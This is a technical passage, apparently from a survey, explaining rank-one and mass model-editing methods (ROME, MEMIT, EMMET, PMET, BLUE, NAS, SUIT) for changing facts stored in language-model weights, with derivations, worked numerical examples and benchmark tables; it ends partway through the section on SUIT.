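Suppose keys and values have two entries each, and the preserved keys are four copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1). Then C = diag(4, 1), a matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The edited matrix must map k = (1, 1) to v = (1, 3).

1. The present output is Wk = (1, 1), so the required change is u = (0, 2).
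2. The inverse of C is diag(0.25, 1), so C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1).
3. The divisor is kᵀC⁻¹k = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so L = (0, 2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6).
4. The update L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6). Adding it to W gives a new matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6).

The new matrix returns (1, 3) for (1, 1), as required. It also changes the output for the common key (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (1, 0.4), and the output for the rare key (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (0, 2.6). If the editor ignored how often each key occurs and used the identity matrix for C, the new W would have rows (1, 0) and (1, 2), and the outputs for both keys would shift equally.

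| | Shift with C = diag(4, 1) | Shift with C = identity |
|---|---|---|
| Edited key (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Common key (1, 0) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Rare key (0, 1) | 1.6 | 1 |
| Sum of squared shifts over the five preserved keys | 3.2 | 5 |

Since (1, 1) is the sum of the other two keys, their shifts must add up to 2, and the editor can choose only how to divide that total. A shift in the common key counts four times, so the least disruptive division puts most of the change on the rare key.

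### Where the damage goes

The same thing happens with thousands of dimensions. Directions in which ordinary keys have large components have large entries in C and small ones in C⁻¹, so the update mostly avoids them. It concentrates on directions that are rare in ordinary text, where changes disturb ordinary keys less. This reduces the total disturbance, but an input that relies on a rare direction can be disturbed more than under a simpler rule, as the key (0, 1) is in the example.

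Verma and colleagues write the effect on any other key k₂ as a fraction of the intended change:

shift in output for k₂ = α(v − Wk), with α = (kᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

In the worked example, α is 0.2 for the common key and 0.8 for the rare one. α is the spillover between overlapping keys described earlier, with the overlap now reweighted by C⁻¹. It should be close to 1 for a paraphrase of the edited fact, because the key comes from the same subject in a new context, and close to 0 for a neighbouring subject. Generalisation and specificity therefore both depend on how well keys separate subjects after this reweighting.

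An edit can also fail to carry over to the same subject named in another language. Verma and colleagues computed α in Llama-3.1-8B between a subject's English name and its name in another language. For German, α peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12, and for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. An English edit therefore passes on less than half of its change to the German name and almost none to the Hindi or Urdu name.

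### Estimating the covariance

C represents everything the edit should leave alone. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 key vectors. They ran randomly chosen Wikipedia articles through the model and recorded the vector entering W at every token, not only at subject names. C depends on the model and the layer but not on the fact being edited, so a researcher can compute it once per layer and reuse it for every edit there.

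The sample must be large enough for C to be invertible. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 entries, so K₀ must contain at least 6,400 linearly independent keys, as Gupta and colleagues note. The original sample is about sixteen times that size. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose keys have 14,336 entries, Verma and colleagues used about 400,000 tokens. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues describe 100,000 samples of Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) gives MEMIT's figure as 44 million tokens, which suggests that each MEMIT sample is a whole passage.

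Using at least 6,400 keys makes the calculation possible but doesn't guarantee an accurate result, because C⁻¹ gives the most weight to the directions that occur least in the sample, and a finite sample estimates those directions least reliably.

### What the derivation assumes

The update is exactly optimal for the problem as stated, but that problem is a simplified version of what an editor wants.

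Multiplication by W is linear, so the formula predicts the layer's own output exactly. But the layers above are nonlinear, so the squared change in this layer's output is only a rough guide to the change in the model's answers. A small shift towards a competing object could change the answer, while a larger shift in another direction could have no visible effect.

In the original derivation, Meng and colleagues minimised ‖W′K₀ − V‖², where V holds the values that the layer is supposed to store. They also assumed that W was the least-squares solution before the edit, so that WC = VK₀ᵀ, although training does not optimise W for this objective. Gupta and colleagues derived the same formula without this assumption by preserving W's current outputs, whether or not they are correct.

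ROME's reliance on sampled keys to represent knowledge is harder to avoid. Every Wikipedia token counts equally in C, so a comma has as much influence as the last token of a person's name. Common words make up much of any text, and an obscure subject may not appear in the sample at all. Its key is then protected only to the extent that it resembles keys that do appear. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) restates the objective in statistical terms. If keys follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C, ROME is the edit that adds the least variance to the layer's output. That is a reasonable definition of a small disturbance to ordinary text, but it does not refer to facts. The same paper argues that edits of this kind can succeed in many MLP layers whether or not those layers recall the fact, which matters for the layer experiments discussed later.

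Finally, the exact constraint applies to an averaged key. A real prompt is unlikely to produce precisely that key, so the model rarely outputs exactly v. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is why enforcing the constraint exactly has no clear benefit over the approximate version in MEMIT.

### Results on CounterFact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL, editing one fact at a time, and compared it with several other editors. Plain fine-tuning trained the second MLP matrix of a single layer on the new fact, and constrained fine-tuning did the same with a cap on how far any weight could move. MEND is a hypernetwork that converts the fine-tuning gradient for a fact into a weight change. They tested the standard version of MEND and one they had trained on CounterFact records.

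| Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited GPT-2 XL) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Almost every method could make the model produce the new object for the edited prompt, but all except ROME failed on paraphrases, neighbouring facts or both. Training MEND on CounterFact raised its generalisation to 97.0% but lowered its specificity to 5.5%, so the edited model also preferred the new object for nearly every neighbouring subject. ROME's specificity was only 2.7 points below that of the unedited model.

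These percentages use the lenient pairwise rule, and the probability margins indicate how much it overstates each method's success. On paraphrases, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one by an average of 62.7 percentage points, compared with 46.6 for fine-tuning and 12.2 for standard MEND, so ROME's generalisation score does not come mainly from small margins. On neighbouring prompts, the old object led by an average of only 5.0 points before editing and 4.2 points after ROME.

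ROME did slightly better on larger models. Its overall score rose from 87.4 on GPT-2 Medium, with 345 million parameters, to 91.5 on GPT-J. On the easier zsRE questions, it reached 99.8% efficacy with GPT-2 XL, though hypernetworks trained specifically on zsRE did better on reworded questions.

### Generated text and human ratings

The text a model generates after an edit gives a better idea of how far the edit reaches. One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After ROME made this edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. After MEND, the model placed Millikan in medicine too, and it described Curie as either a physicist or a medical scientist, depending on the wording of the prompt.

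The model made up the vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible but probably false details to go with a new fact. After an edit that made the ice hockey player Marián Hossa a baseball player, the model generated text in which Hossa complained about lacking a good fastball, then described him as the first African-American in the major leagues.

Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare generated passages for each of 50 edits. The volunteers saw, in shuffled order, passages from unedited GPT-2 XL, the model edited with ROME and the model edited with constrained fine-tuning. They ranked the passages for consistency with the inserted fact and for fluency, giving 150 judgements of each kind. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's passage as more consistent than the fine-tuned model's, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent.

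The volunteers noticed a loss of fluency in ROME's text that the automatic entropy measure did not detect, since ROME scored 621.9 and constrained fine-tuning 621.4. ROME's advantage in consistency is less surprising, because constrained fine-tuning works on only about half of paraphrases. The volunteers did not compare ROME with plain fine-tuning or MEND.

### Later tests on other models

ROME's single-edit results have held up in some later models. Gupta and colleagues used the corrected code to make 1,000 separate CounterFact edits to each of three models, changing one layer. Llama-2-7B reached 100% efficacy, 96.7% generalisation and 80.8% specificity, close to GPT-J's results.

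The November 2026 results from Verma and colleagues are much weaker. They edited layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, chosen by trying nine layers, and used a multilingual version of CounterFact. After edits made in English, the new object was more probable than the old one on only 50.8% of the English prompts. The same edits scored 72.6% in German. ROME should work best in the language of the edit, so something in the set-up may have lowered the English figure. On zsRE, ROME reached 76.1% in English. Near-perfect efficacy on GPT-2 XL therefore does not guarantee the same on a newer model, even for a single fact.

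## Editing thousands of facts across several layers: the MEMIT method

ROME inserts one fact per update, so inserting 10,000 facts takes 10,000 updates in sequence. MEMIT solves for all the facts together and divides the change among several layers.

### From an exact constraint to a sum of squared errors

The keys of the new facts form the columns of K₁, and the values they should produce form the columns of V₁. ROME's constraint would become W′K₁ = V₁, which can be impossible to satisfy. For example, two facts about the same subject share a key but usually need different values. MEMIT therefore penalises errors on the new facts instead of requiring an exact match.

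Let R = V₁ − WK₁ hold the change in output that each new fact needs, which papers on editing call the residual. MEMIT chooses the weight change Δ that minimises

‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖ΔK₁ − R‖²

The first term is the disturbance to the preserved keys, and the second is the amount by which the edits miss their targets. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

ΔK₀K₀ᵀ + (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ = 0

Write C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ and collect the terms in Δ:

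Δ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, and so Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Meng and colleagues set C₀ to λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary text. λ works like a count of preserved keys, so a larger λ gives the old knowledge more weight relative to the new. Multiplying the covariance by a constant had no effect in ROME, but it matters in MEMIT because the preserved keys and the new facts are now weighted against each other in one sum.

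### How much of the change gets through

Take the earlier example, with C₀ = diag(4, 1), an edited key k = (1, 1) and a wanted change in output of (0, 2). For a single fact, the MEMIT update is the ROME update multiplied by

s / (1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

Here s is 1.25, so the fraction is 1.25/2.25, or about 0.56. The output for the edited key changes by 1.11 instead of 2, and the unwanted shifts in the outputs for other keys shrink to the same fraction of their original size.

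The average of kkᵀ over the five preserved keys in the example is diag(0.8, 0.2), so diag(4, 1) corresponds to λ = 5. Other values of λ give different compromises:

| | Change in edited key (2 wanted) | Shift in common key (1, 0) | Shift in rare key (0, 1) | Sum of squared shifts over preserved keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 25 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| λ = 5 | 1.11 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
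| λ = 1 | 1.72 | 0.34 | 1.38 | 2.38 |
| Exact constraint (ROME) | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 3.20 |

A shortfall of this size is realistic. Over the sampled keys, s averages exactly d/λ, where d is the number of entries in a key. LLaMA3-8B's keys have 14,336 entries, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* used λ = 15,000. The average s is then 0.96, and one layer would deliver about half of the requested change for a key with that value. Keys that are rarer in ordinary text have a larger s and receive more of the change.

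Meng and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied λ on GPT-J. As λ increased, specificity and fluency rose steadily, while efficacy and generalisation fell. The overall score peaked when λ was around 10,000. They chose 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for GPT-NeoX.

### The algorithm

MEMIT first computes what the subject's hidden state should be at the target layer L, the highest layer it edits. It then changes the MLPs from the lowest edited layer upwards so that together they produce that state.

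1. For each fact, the researcher adds a trial vector δ to the hidden state at the last subject token in layer L. As in ROME, gradient descent adjusts the trial vector until the model predicts the new object. This takes 25 steps on GPT-J, with a cap on the length of δ that the next section explains. The result is the wanted hidden state, z.
2. At the lowest edited layer l, the researcher runs the model and records each subject's key there, along with its current hidden state h at layer L.
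3. The layer's share of the remaining change is (z − h)/(L − l + 1).
4. These shares form the columns of R, and the formula above gives the change to that layer's W.
5. The researcher moves up one layer and repeats steps 2 to 4 on the changed model.

In GPT-J the edited layers are 3 to 8, so the divisors are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each layer would contribute one sixth of the total change if its edit produced exactly the intended change and the layers above preserved it. Neither condition holds in practice. An edit at layer 3 also changes the inputs to layers 4 to 8, and therefore their keys, so the researcher has to run the model again before editing the next layer.

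Measuring the remaining gap again at every layer also makes up for part of the shortfall. Suppose each of the six layers delivers 0.56 of the change assigned to it, like the one in the example. A single layer would achieve 1.11 of the wanted 2. Six layers would achieve 1.64 in total, with 0.19 coming from the first and 0.45 from the last. Meng and colleagues gave a different reason for spreading the change, citing earlier evidence that edited models are more robust when the changes to their parameters are small.

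### Choosing the range of layers

To choose the layers, Meng and colleagues traced 501 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, with and without severing the MLPs at the last subject token. The gap between the two results, which reflects the MLPs' contribution, was largest at layers 3 to 8 and shrank after that. For GPT-NeoX they chose layers 6 to 10. Later papers mostly use layers 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL and 4 to 8 in LLaMA3-8B.

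Editing more layers within the range that tracing identified improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity. The benefit depends on batch size. Gupta and colleagues ran MEMIT on a single layer and found that it could handle up to 1,024 facts at once in GPT-2 XL, 4,096 in GPT-J and 256 in Llama-2-7B. For larger batches, spreading the edits across several layers worked better in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2-7B.

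### Ten thousand facts in GPT-J

The main test inserted 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J. MEMIT, fine-tuning and the hypernetwork MEND each applied all the edits at once, while ROME applied them one at a time. The fine-tuning baseline used weight decay, a penalty that discourages large changes to the weights.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
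| None (unedited GPT-J) | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
| ROME, one at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

MEND kept its specificity only because it had almost no effect on the model. ROME scored at chance under the pairwise rule, which suggests that the model could no longer distinguish the old objects from the new ones. MEMIT made nearly all the edits and kept the text fluent, but specificity fell by almost ten points. On GPT-NeoX, MEMIT reached 97.2% efficacy, 82.2% generalisation and 70.8% specificity, down from 81.6% before editing.

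The comparison with ROME does not isolate the effect of the new formula. ROME still worked well after 10 edits but had begun to degrade by 32, so much of the damage comes from applying updates in sequence. ROME also changed only one layer, while MEMIT changed six, and ROME's code at the time had the fault that could make some updates enormous. For very small batches, ROME generalised better than MEMIT, with slightly lower specificity.

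MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the 10,000 edits, and 6.5 of those hours were spent finding the target hidden states one at a time. These searches are independent, so they could run in parallel. ROME took 12.3 hours, and its updates have to run in order.

Some relations were harder to edit than others. Changing which sport an athlete plays was difficult with every method, and for that relation and product ownership, MEMIT's generalisation improved only as its specificity fell. When a batch mixed two relations, the scores were close to the average of those from editing each relation separately.

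Meng and colleagues also inserted true facts. After they added the results of the November 2022 US elections, GPT-J reached 100% efficacy and 94% generalisation. In another trial, they inserted the constellations of 289 stars, and the model's accuracy on them rose from 53% to 86%.

More recent results under the stricter top-answer rule are weaker. When Liu and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact edits into Qwen3-8B as a batch, efficacy was 91.3%, but the model gave the new answer for only 49.0% of paraphrases.

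### One objective behind ROME and MEMIT

Gupta and colleagues pointed out that MEMIT combines two separate ideas, a formula for changing one layer and a rule for dividing the change among layers. Without that rule, MEMIT has the same aim as ROME, which is to keep the outputs for the preserved keys unchanged and make the new keys produce the new values. Gupta and colleagues call this the preservation-memorisation objective.

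When editing one fact at a time in a single layer, MEMIT and ROME differed by at most 0.2 points on generalisation and specificity in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The difference was larger in Llama-2-7B, where MEMIT scored 91.7% on generalisation, five points below ROME, and 82.8% on specificity, two points above it. A weaker update would lower generalisation and raise specificity in this way.

Gupta and colleagues then derived a version of ROME for batches, called EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing algorithm for Transformers):

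Δ = R(K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹

For a single fact, this is the ROME update. For many facts, the matrix in brackets is invertible only if no edited key is a linear combination of the others. Even then, it was often close to non-invertible, which causes large numerical errors, so 0.1 was added to each diagonal entry.

EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically for batches of up to 10,000 facts. After batches of 256 edits to Llama-2-7B, they also reduced performance on four general language tasks by similar amounts. Gupta and colleagues had suspected that MEMIT's approximate constraint caused this kind of damage and that EMMET's exact one would do less harm.

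The added 0.1 makes this weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and colleagues use a matrix identity to relate the two formulas, and the same identity shows that EMMET with 0.1 on the diagonal is exactly the MEMIT update with λ ten times smaller. The batch experiments therefore compared two settings of one method. The smaller λ also explains why EMMET needed a larger preservation weight than MEMIT to reach its best score.

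Liu and colleagues describe the methods as points on a scale set by λ. As λ approaches zero, the MEMIT update becomes ROME's for one fact and EMMET's for many. As λ approaches infinity, the update is confined to the null space of the preserved keys, which is close to what AlphaEdit does (see the section on null-space projection).

### PMET

MEMIT's target hidden state includes what both the attention and MLP layers have added, but MEMIT makes the whole change through the MLPs. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *PMET* that this makes the target imprecise. Their method adds one trial vector to the attention output and another to the MLP output at layer L, and optimises both together. It then discards the attention vector and uses only the MLP vector to update the weights.

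They justified leaving the attention weights unchanged by following 1,209 facts through GPT-J. The MLPs' effect on the last token settled after layer 15, while attention kept changing the hidden state in varying directions. They inferred that attention stores general patterns for extracting knowledge but few facts. Measurements of similarity between vectors are limited evidence for that conclusion.

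PMET also divides the remaining change by √(L − l + 1) instead of L − l + 1, so the first of six layers receives 41% of it instead of 17%. In the six-layer example above, the total delivered would rise from 1.64 to 1.85. Li and colleagues tested both rules with 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
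| PMET | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
| PMET with MEMIT's division rule | 96.7 | 78.4 | 77.3 |

With MEMIT's rule, PMET generalised worse than MEMIT but had better specificity, so its advantage over MEMIT depends on the larger shares. Optimising the attention output as well raised generalisation by 3.8 points at 10,000 edits but slightly reduced it at 1,000 and 5,623.

### Criticism of spreading the change

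Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, argue that MEMIT should not divide the change among layers. In one experiment, they added each layer's share directly to that layer's MLP output, one layer at a time, and measured how much the new object's probability rose. The last layer's share raised it by nearly 100 percentage points, but the first layer's share raised it by less than 10 in all three models they tested. When they instead optimised a separate vector for each layer, each vector produced nearly the full rise.

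This experiment tests each share alone, but MEMIT relies on their sum, and a fifth or a sixth of a change should have a small effect by itself. Their theoretical argument has a similar weakness. They derive an upper limit on the difference between MEMIT's update at a layer and an update that would make the whole change there, and show that the limit rises with distance from layer L. But MEMIT does not try to make the whole change at each layer. They also conclude that the limit rises with the number of earlier edits whose keys the editor protects, but those keys enter the formula inside an inverse, which would normally make the limit smaller.

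They have better evidence that MEMIT edits more layers than it needs to. They edited the layers in order, optimising a new vector at each and stopping once the loss was low enough. In LLaMA3-8B this took an average of 25 steps at layer 4, 11 at layer 5, 0.6 at layer 6 and none at layers 7 and 8. Two layers were nearly always enough, so their alternative, BLUE (Boundary Layer UpdatE), edits only the first and last layers of the range and computes a separate target for each.

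BLUE's largest gains came in sequential editing. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B in steps of 100, it raised MEMIT's efficacy from 65.7% to 99.6% and its specificity from 51.6% to 83.8%. Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 35.59% across methods, but most of that improvement came from editors that were failing. For AlphaEdit, the average gain was 2.5% on LLaMA3-8B and 0.03% on GPT-J.

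The results for a single batch of 10,000 CounterFact edits are more mixed:

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 93.5 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 83.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT with BLUE | 99.3 | 93.8 | 79.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.7 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6 | 97.4 | 64.9 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 79.6 | 65.9 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
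| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT with BLUE | 87.5 | 78.1 | 65.4 | 75.9 |

In every model, BLUE strengthened the edits but reduced specificity, as lowering λ does. Li and colleagues kept MEMIT's other settings unchanged, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain plain MEMIT could have matched with a smaller λ. On LLaMA3-8B, BLUE gained 20 points of generalisation and lost 5 of specificity, which is a good trade, but on GPT-J it gained 10 and lost 9.

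Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, keep all the layers but reverse the direction of the calculation. They optimise the desired hidden state at the first edited layer instead of the last, then run the model forward from it and use the resulting hidden states at the later layers as the targets there. These targets are compatible with one another because a single forward pass produces them all, whereas MEMIT's shares are fractions of a vector computed for a different layer. The computational complexity and the rest of the editing procedure are the same as MEMIT's.

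## Limiting how far the subject's hidden state moves

ROME and MEMIT both search for a vector that makes the model produce o\*. Without a limit, the search can find a vector so large that the model answers o\* to almost any question about the subject. Editing methods therefore restrict the search, most directly by capping how far the subject's hidden state may move.

### Why an unlimited search is dangerous

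The main term in the loss rewards a high probability of o\* after the edit prompt. A longer vector usually raises that probability, which can always get closer to 100%, so gradient descent tends to keep lengthening the vector until something stops it. The model then receives much the same vector whichever question about the subject follows.

Suppose an edit should make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. After "The Space Needle is in", the raw score of "Paris" starts 4 points below that of "Seattle", and adding a trial vector to the subject's hidden state raises it by 6. "Paris" now leads by 2 points, which gives it a probability of 88% if no other answer competes. After "The Space Needle was designed by", "Paris" starts 10 points behind the right name, and the same vector raises it by only 3, so the model still gives the right name. If scores rose in proportion to the vector's length,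 a vector four times as long would add 24 points on the first prompt and 12 on the second. The loss on the edit prompt would be lower than with the shorter vector, but the model would answer "Paris" to both prompts.

Real models are not linear in this way, because each layer rescales the hidden state to a roughly fixed length before using it. The effect of an edit therefore depends on its size relative to the original state. If a state has a norm (length) of 100 and the editor adds a perpendicular vector of norm 1,000, the original state contributes only about a tenth of the length of the rescaled result. Later layers receive very little of the original information about the subject.

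### Early stopping, weight decay and the clamp

ROME stops its search once the loss falls to 0.05. In the example above, a lead of about 3 points would be enough. But early stopping does not limit the vector's length when a fact is hard to insert, because the loss may never fall that far.

Weight decay adds a penalty that grows with the length of the change δ. Park and colleagues write it as 0.5‖δ‖². Meng and colleagues also list a weight decay of 0.5 for ROME on GPT-J, along with a factor of 0.0625 for the KL penalty. ROME's code, however, uses a different formula:

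penalty = 0.5 ‖δ‖ / ‖v₀‖²

For a change three-quarters as long as the original vector v₀, the penalty is 0.375/‖v₀‖. This is 0.075 if v₀ has a norm of 5, which is enough to prevent early stopping, but less than 0.01 if the norm is 60. The same setting can therefore restrain the search in one model and have almost no effect in another.

The clamp is a hard limit. After each step of the search, the editor compares the length of δ with a fixed fraction c of the original hidden state's norm. If δ is too long, the editor shortens it without changing its direction:

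if ‖δ‖ > c‖h‖, replace δ with δ · c‖h‖ / ‖δ‖

Meng and colleagues set c to 3/4 for GPT-J and 3/10 for GPT-NeoX. If the original state has a norm of 100 and the search produces a change of norm 120, the clamp reduces the norm of the change to 75 in GPT-J or 30 in GPT-NeoX. The search continues from the shortened vector, so it can still find a better direction.

A cap below 1 also limits how far the state can turn, since the sine of the largest possible angle is c:

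| For an original state of norm 100 | c = 3/4 | c = 3/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 75 | 30 |
| Possible norm afterwards | 25 to 175 | 70 to 130 |
| Largest turn | 49° | 17° |

With a cap of 1 or more, the change could cancel the original state completely. Meng and colleagues ran ablations (experiments that vary one design choice at a time) on the choice of layers, the type of module and λ, but not on the cap, so their ablations do not show how many edits fail because of it.

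ROME's code also uses a clamp, but sets it as a multiple of the original norm of one MLP's output, not of the whole hidden state, so it is not directly comparable to MEMIT's fractions. The algorithm does not fix this multiple. The repository for *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) keeps such settings in a separate file for each model.

### Hidden states, weights and outputs

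An editor can limit how much the hidden state, the weight matrix or the model's outputs change. Limiting one does not guarantee a useful limit on the others.

For ROME's exact update, the size of the weight change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is

‖Δ‖ = ‖u‖ · ‖C⁻¹k‖ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Capping the change in output, u, does not cap the weight change, because this expression also depends on the key. If the key were ten times shorter, the same u would need a weight change ten times as large. The fault in ROME's original code made some weight changes enormous even though the code clamped the value vector.

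A smaller weight change is not necessarily safer, either. In the worked example from the ROME section, the update with C = diag(4, 1) disturbs the preserved keys less than the update that ignores how often keys occur, even though it is larger (1.65 versus 1.41).

Capping how far the edited subject's hidden state moves also does not limit how far other subjects' hidden states move. In the same example, a subject with the key (1, 3) would receive 2.6 times the change intended for the edited subject, because its key has a larger component in the direction that the update uses.

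The length of a change to the hidden state is also a poor guide to its effect on the answer. Park and colleagues took the changes that the ordinary search found for 1,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B and split each into two parts. One part lay in a plane that their method, SUIT, had identified as important for the edit. Adding this part alone gave the new object an average probability of 67%, although it held only 24% of the squared length. Adding the other part alone gave 59%.

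The KL penalty acts on outputs directly, but only for one short prompt.

### Norm-Anchor Scaling

MEMIT's clamp depends on the hidden state's current norm, so in sequential editing, an edit that increases the norm also raises the limit for later edits. In the worst case, with c = 3/4, a state of norm 100 grows to 175 after one edit and 306 after the next.

*Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feedback loop. As the edited weights grow, the search finds longer value vectors, and inserting these makes the weights grow further. The paper's remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), ties the length of every new value vector to the unedited model.

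Before the real edits begin, the researcher makes 1,000 pilot edits on the unedited model and averages the squared norms of the resulting value vectors. Call this average a. During editing, NAS rescales each proposed value v̂ to the same length:

v = v̂ · √a / ‖v̂‖

The pilot values had an average norm of about 5.3 in LLaMA3-8B and 63 in GPT-J. In LLaMA3-8B, NAS would rescale a later value to a norm of about 5.3, whether its original norm was 20 or 4. This fixes the new value's length, but the size of the change still depends on the old value. If the old value had the same length but pointed the opposite way, the change would be twice that length.

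The argument that this keeps the weights finite starts from an exact identity. With C equal to the identity matrix, ROME's update is Δ = ukᵀ/‖k‖², where u = v − Wk. Expanding ‖W + Δ‖² gives

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (2uᵀWk + ‖u‖²) / ‖k‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²) / ‖k‖²

The weight norm therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces. For other choices of C, the same identity holds with WC^½ in place of W and C^−½k in place of k.

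Liu and colleagues measured how the lengths of old and new values changed during editing. Both squared norms rose roughly in line with ‖W‖², but those of the new values rose faster, which implies exponential growth in the weights. With NAS, the new values have a fixed squared norm a, while the old values still lengthen as W grows. If the old values satisfy ‖Wk‖² ≈ s‖W‖² + b, and K is the average of 1/‖k‖², then on average

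‖Wₙ‖² ≈ (1 − Ks)‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + K(a − b)

When Ks is between 0 and 1, this settles at (a − b)/s instead of growing without limit.

Liu and colleagues present this as a formal proof, but s and b come from straight lines fitted to their experiments. The result holds only if those relationships continue beyond the range they measured, and it concerns the average norm, not every sequence of edits. The identity alone guarantees only that ‖W‖² rises by at most a/‖k‖² per edit, which rules out exponential growth as long as keys do not become very short. The derivation applies to ROME's exact single-fact update, while their main experiments add NAS to AlphaEdit, which restricts the directions in which the weights may change (see the next section).

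NAS delayed collapse for every editor tested. Each test inserted CounterFact facts one at a time and recorded when the overall score, under the lenient pairwise rule, fell below 60. The editors PRUNE and RECT restrict the weight change itself.

| Editor | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-8B with NAS | GPT-J | GPT-J with NAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
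| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | No collapse | 17,000 | No collapse |

"No collapse" means the score stayed above 60 for all 20,877 edits. The more than fourfold delay the paper reports is an average for LLaMA3-8B, and the gains on GPT-J were smaller. MEMIT still collapsed with NAS, even though NAS suppressed the rapid growth of the weights, so controlling the norm is not enough to keep an edited model working.

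After the full sequence on LLaMA3-8B, adding NAS to AlphaEdit raised efficacy from 66.3% to 98.0%, generalisation from 58.8% to 82.7% and specificity from 50.0% to 60.4%. The unedited model's specificity was 89.8%, so many neighbouring facts were still lost. Liu and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 72.2% across editors, but they measured it when each original editor had collapsed, which favours NAS.

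### SUIT

NAS controls the length of the new value but not its direction. SUIT (Subspace Knowledge Edit) limits the directions an edit can use. Park and colleagues argue that the usual key and hidden-state change both contain components the edit does not need. SUIT removes these components and then computes the weight change with AlphaEdit's formula.

For the key, Park and colleagues recorded the vectors of 10,000 subjects from ParaRel, a dataset of facts from Wikidata. They applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the keys' total squared length they account for. They took the top directions until these accounted for a chosen share τ of the total, 40% for LLaMA3-8B and 60% for GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B. With those directions as the columns of U, the new key is

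k′ = k − UUᵀk

The removed directions are meant to represent features that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun. An edit that relies on them can also affect unrelated subjects.

Suppose the edited subject has the key (3, 1, 0), a neighbour has the key (3, 0, 1), and the first entry is the shared component. An exact update that treats all directions equally would give the neighbour nine-tenths of the intended change. If the editor instead sets the first entry to zero and uses (0, 1, 0) as the key, the edited subject still receives the full change and the neighbour receives none, although the weight change is about three times as large.

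Park and colleagues found that this also happens in LLaMA3-8B. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the shared component accounted for 81% of the squared effect of AlphaEdit's update, 68% of MEMIT's and 2% of SUIT's. But the removed directions also contained 28% of the variance among the keys of 5,000 CounterFact subjects, so removing them discards some information that identifies individual subjects.

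For the hidden state, SUIT searches for two unit vectors separately for each edit. The vector w₁ is meant to represent the new object, and w₂ the old one. The edit swaps the hidden state's components along them:

δ′ = (h·w₂ − h·w₁)(w₁ − w₂)

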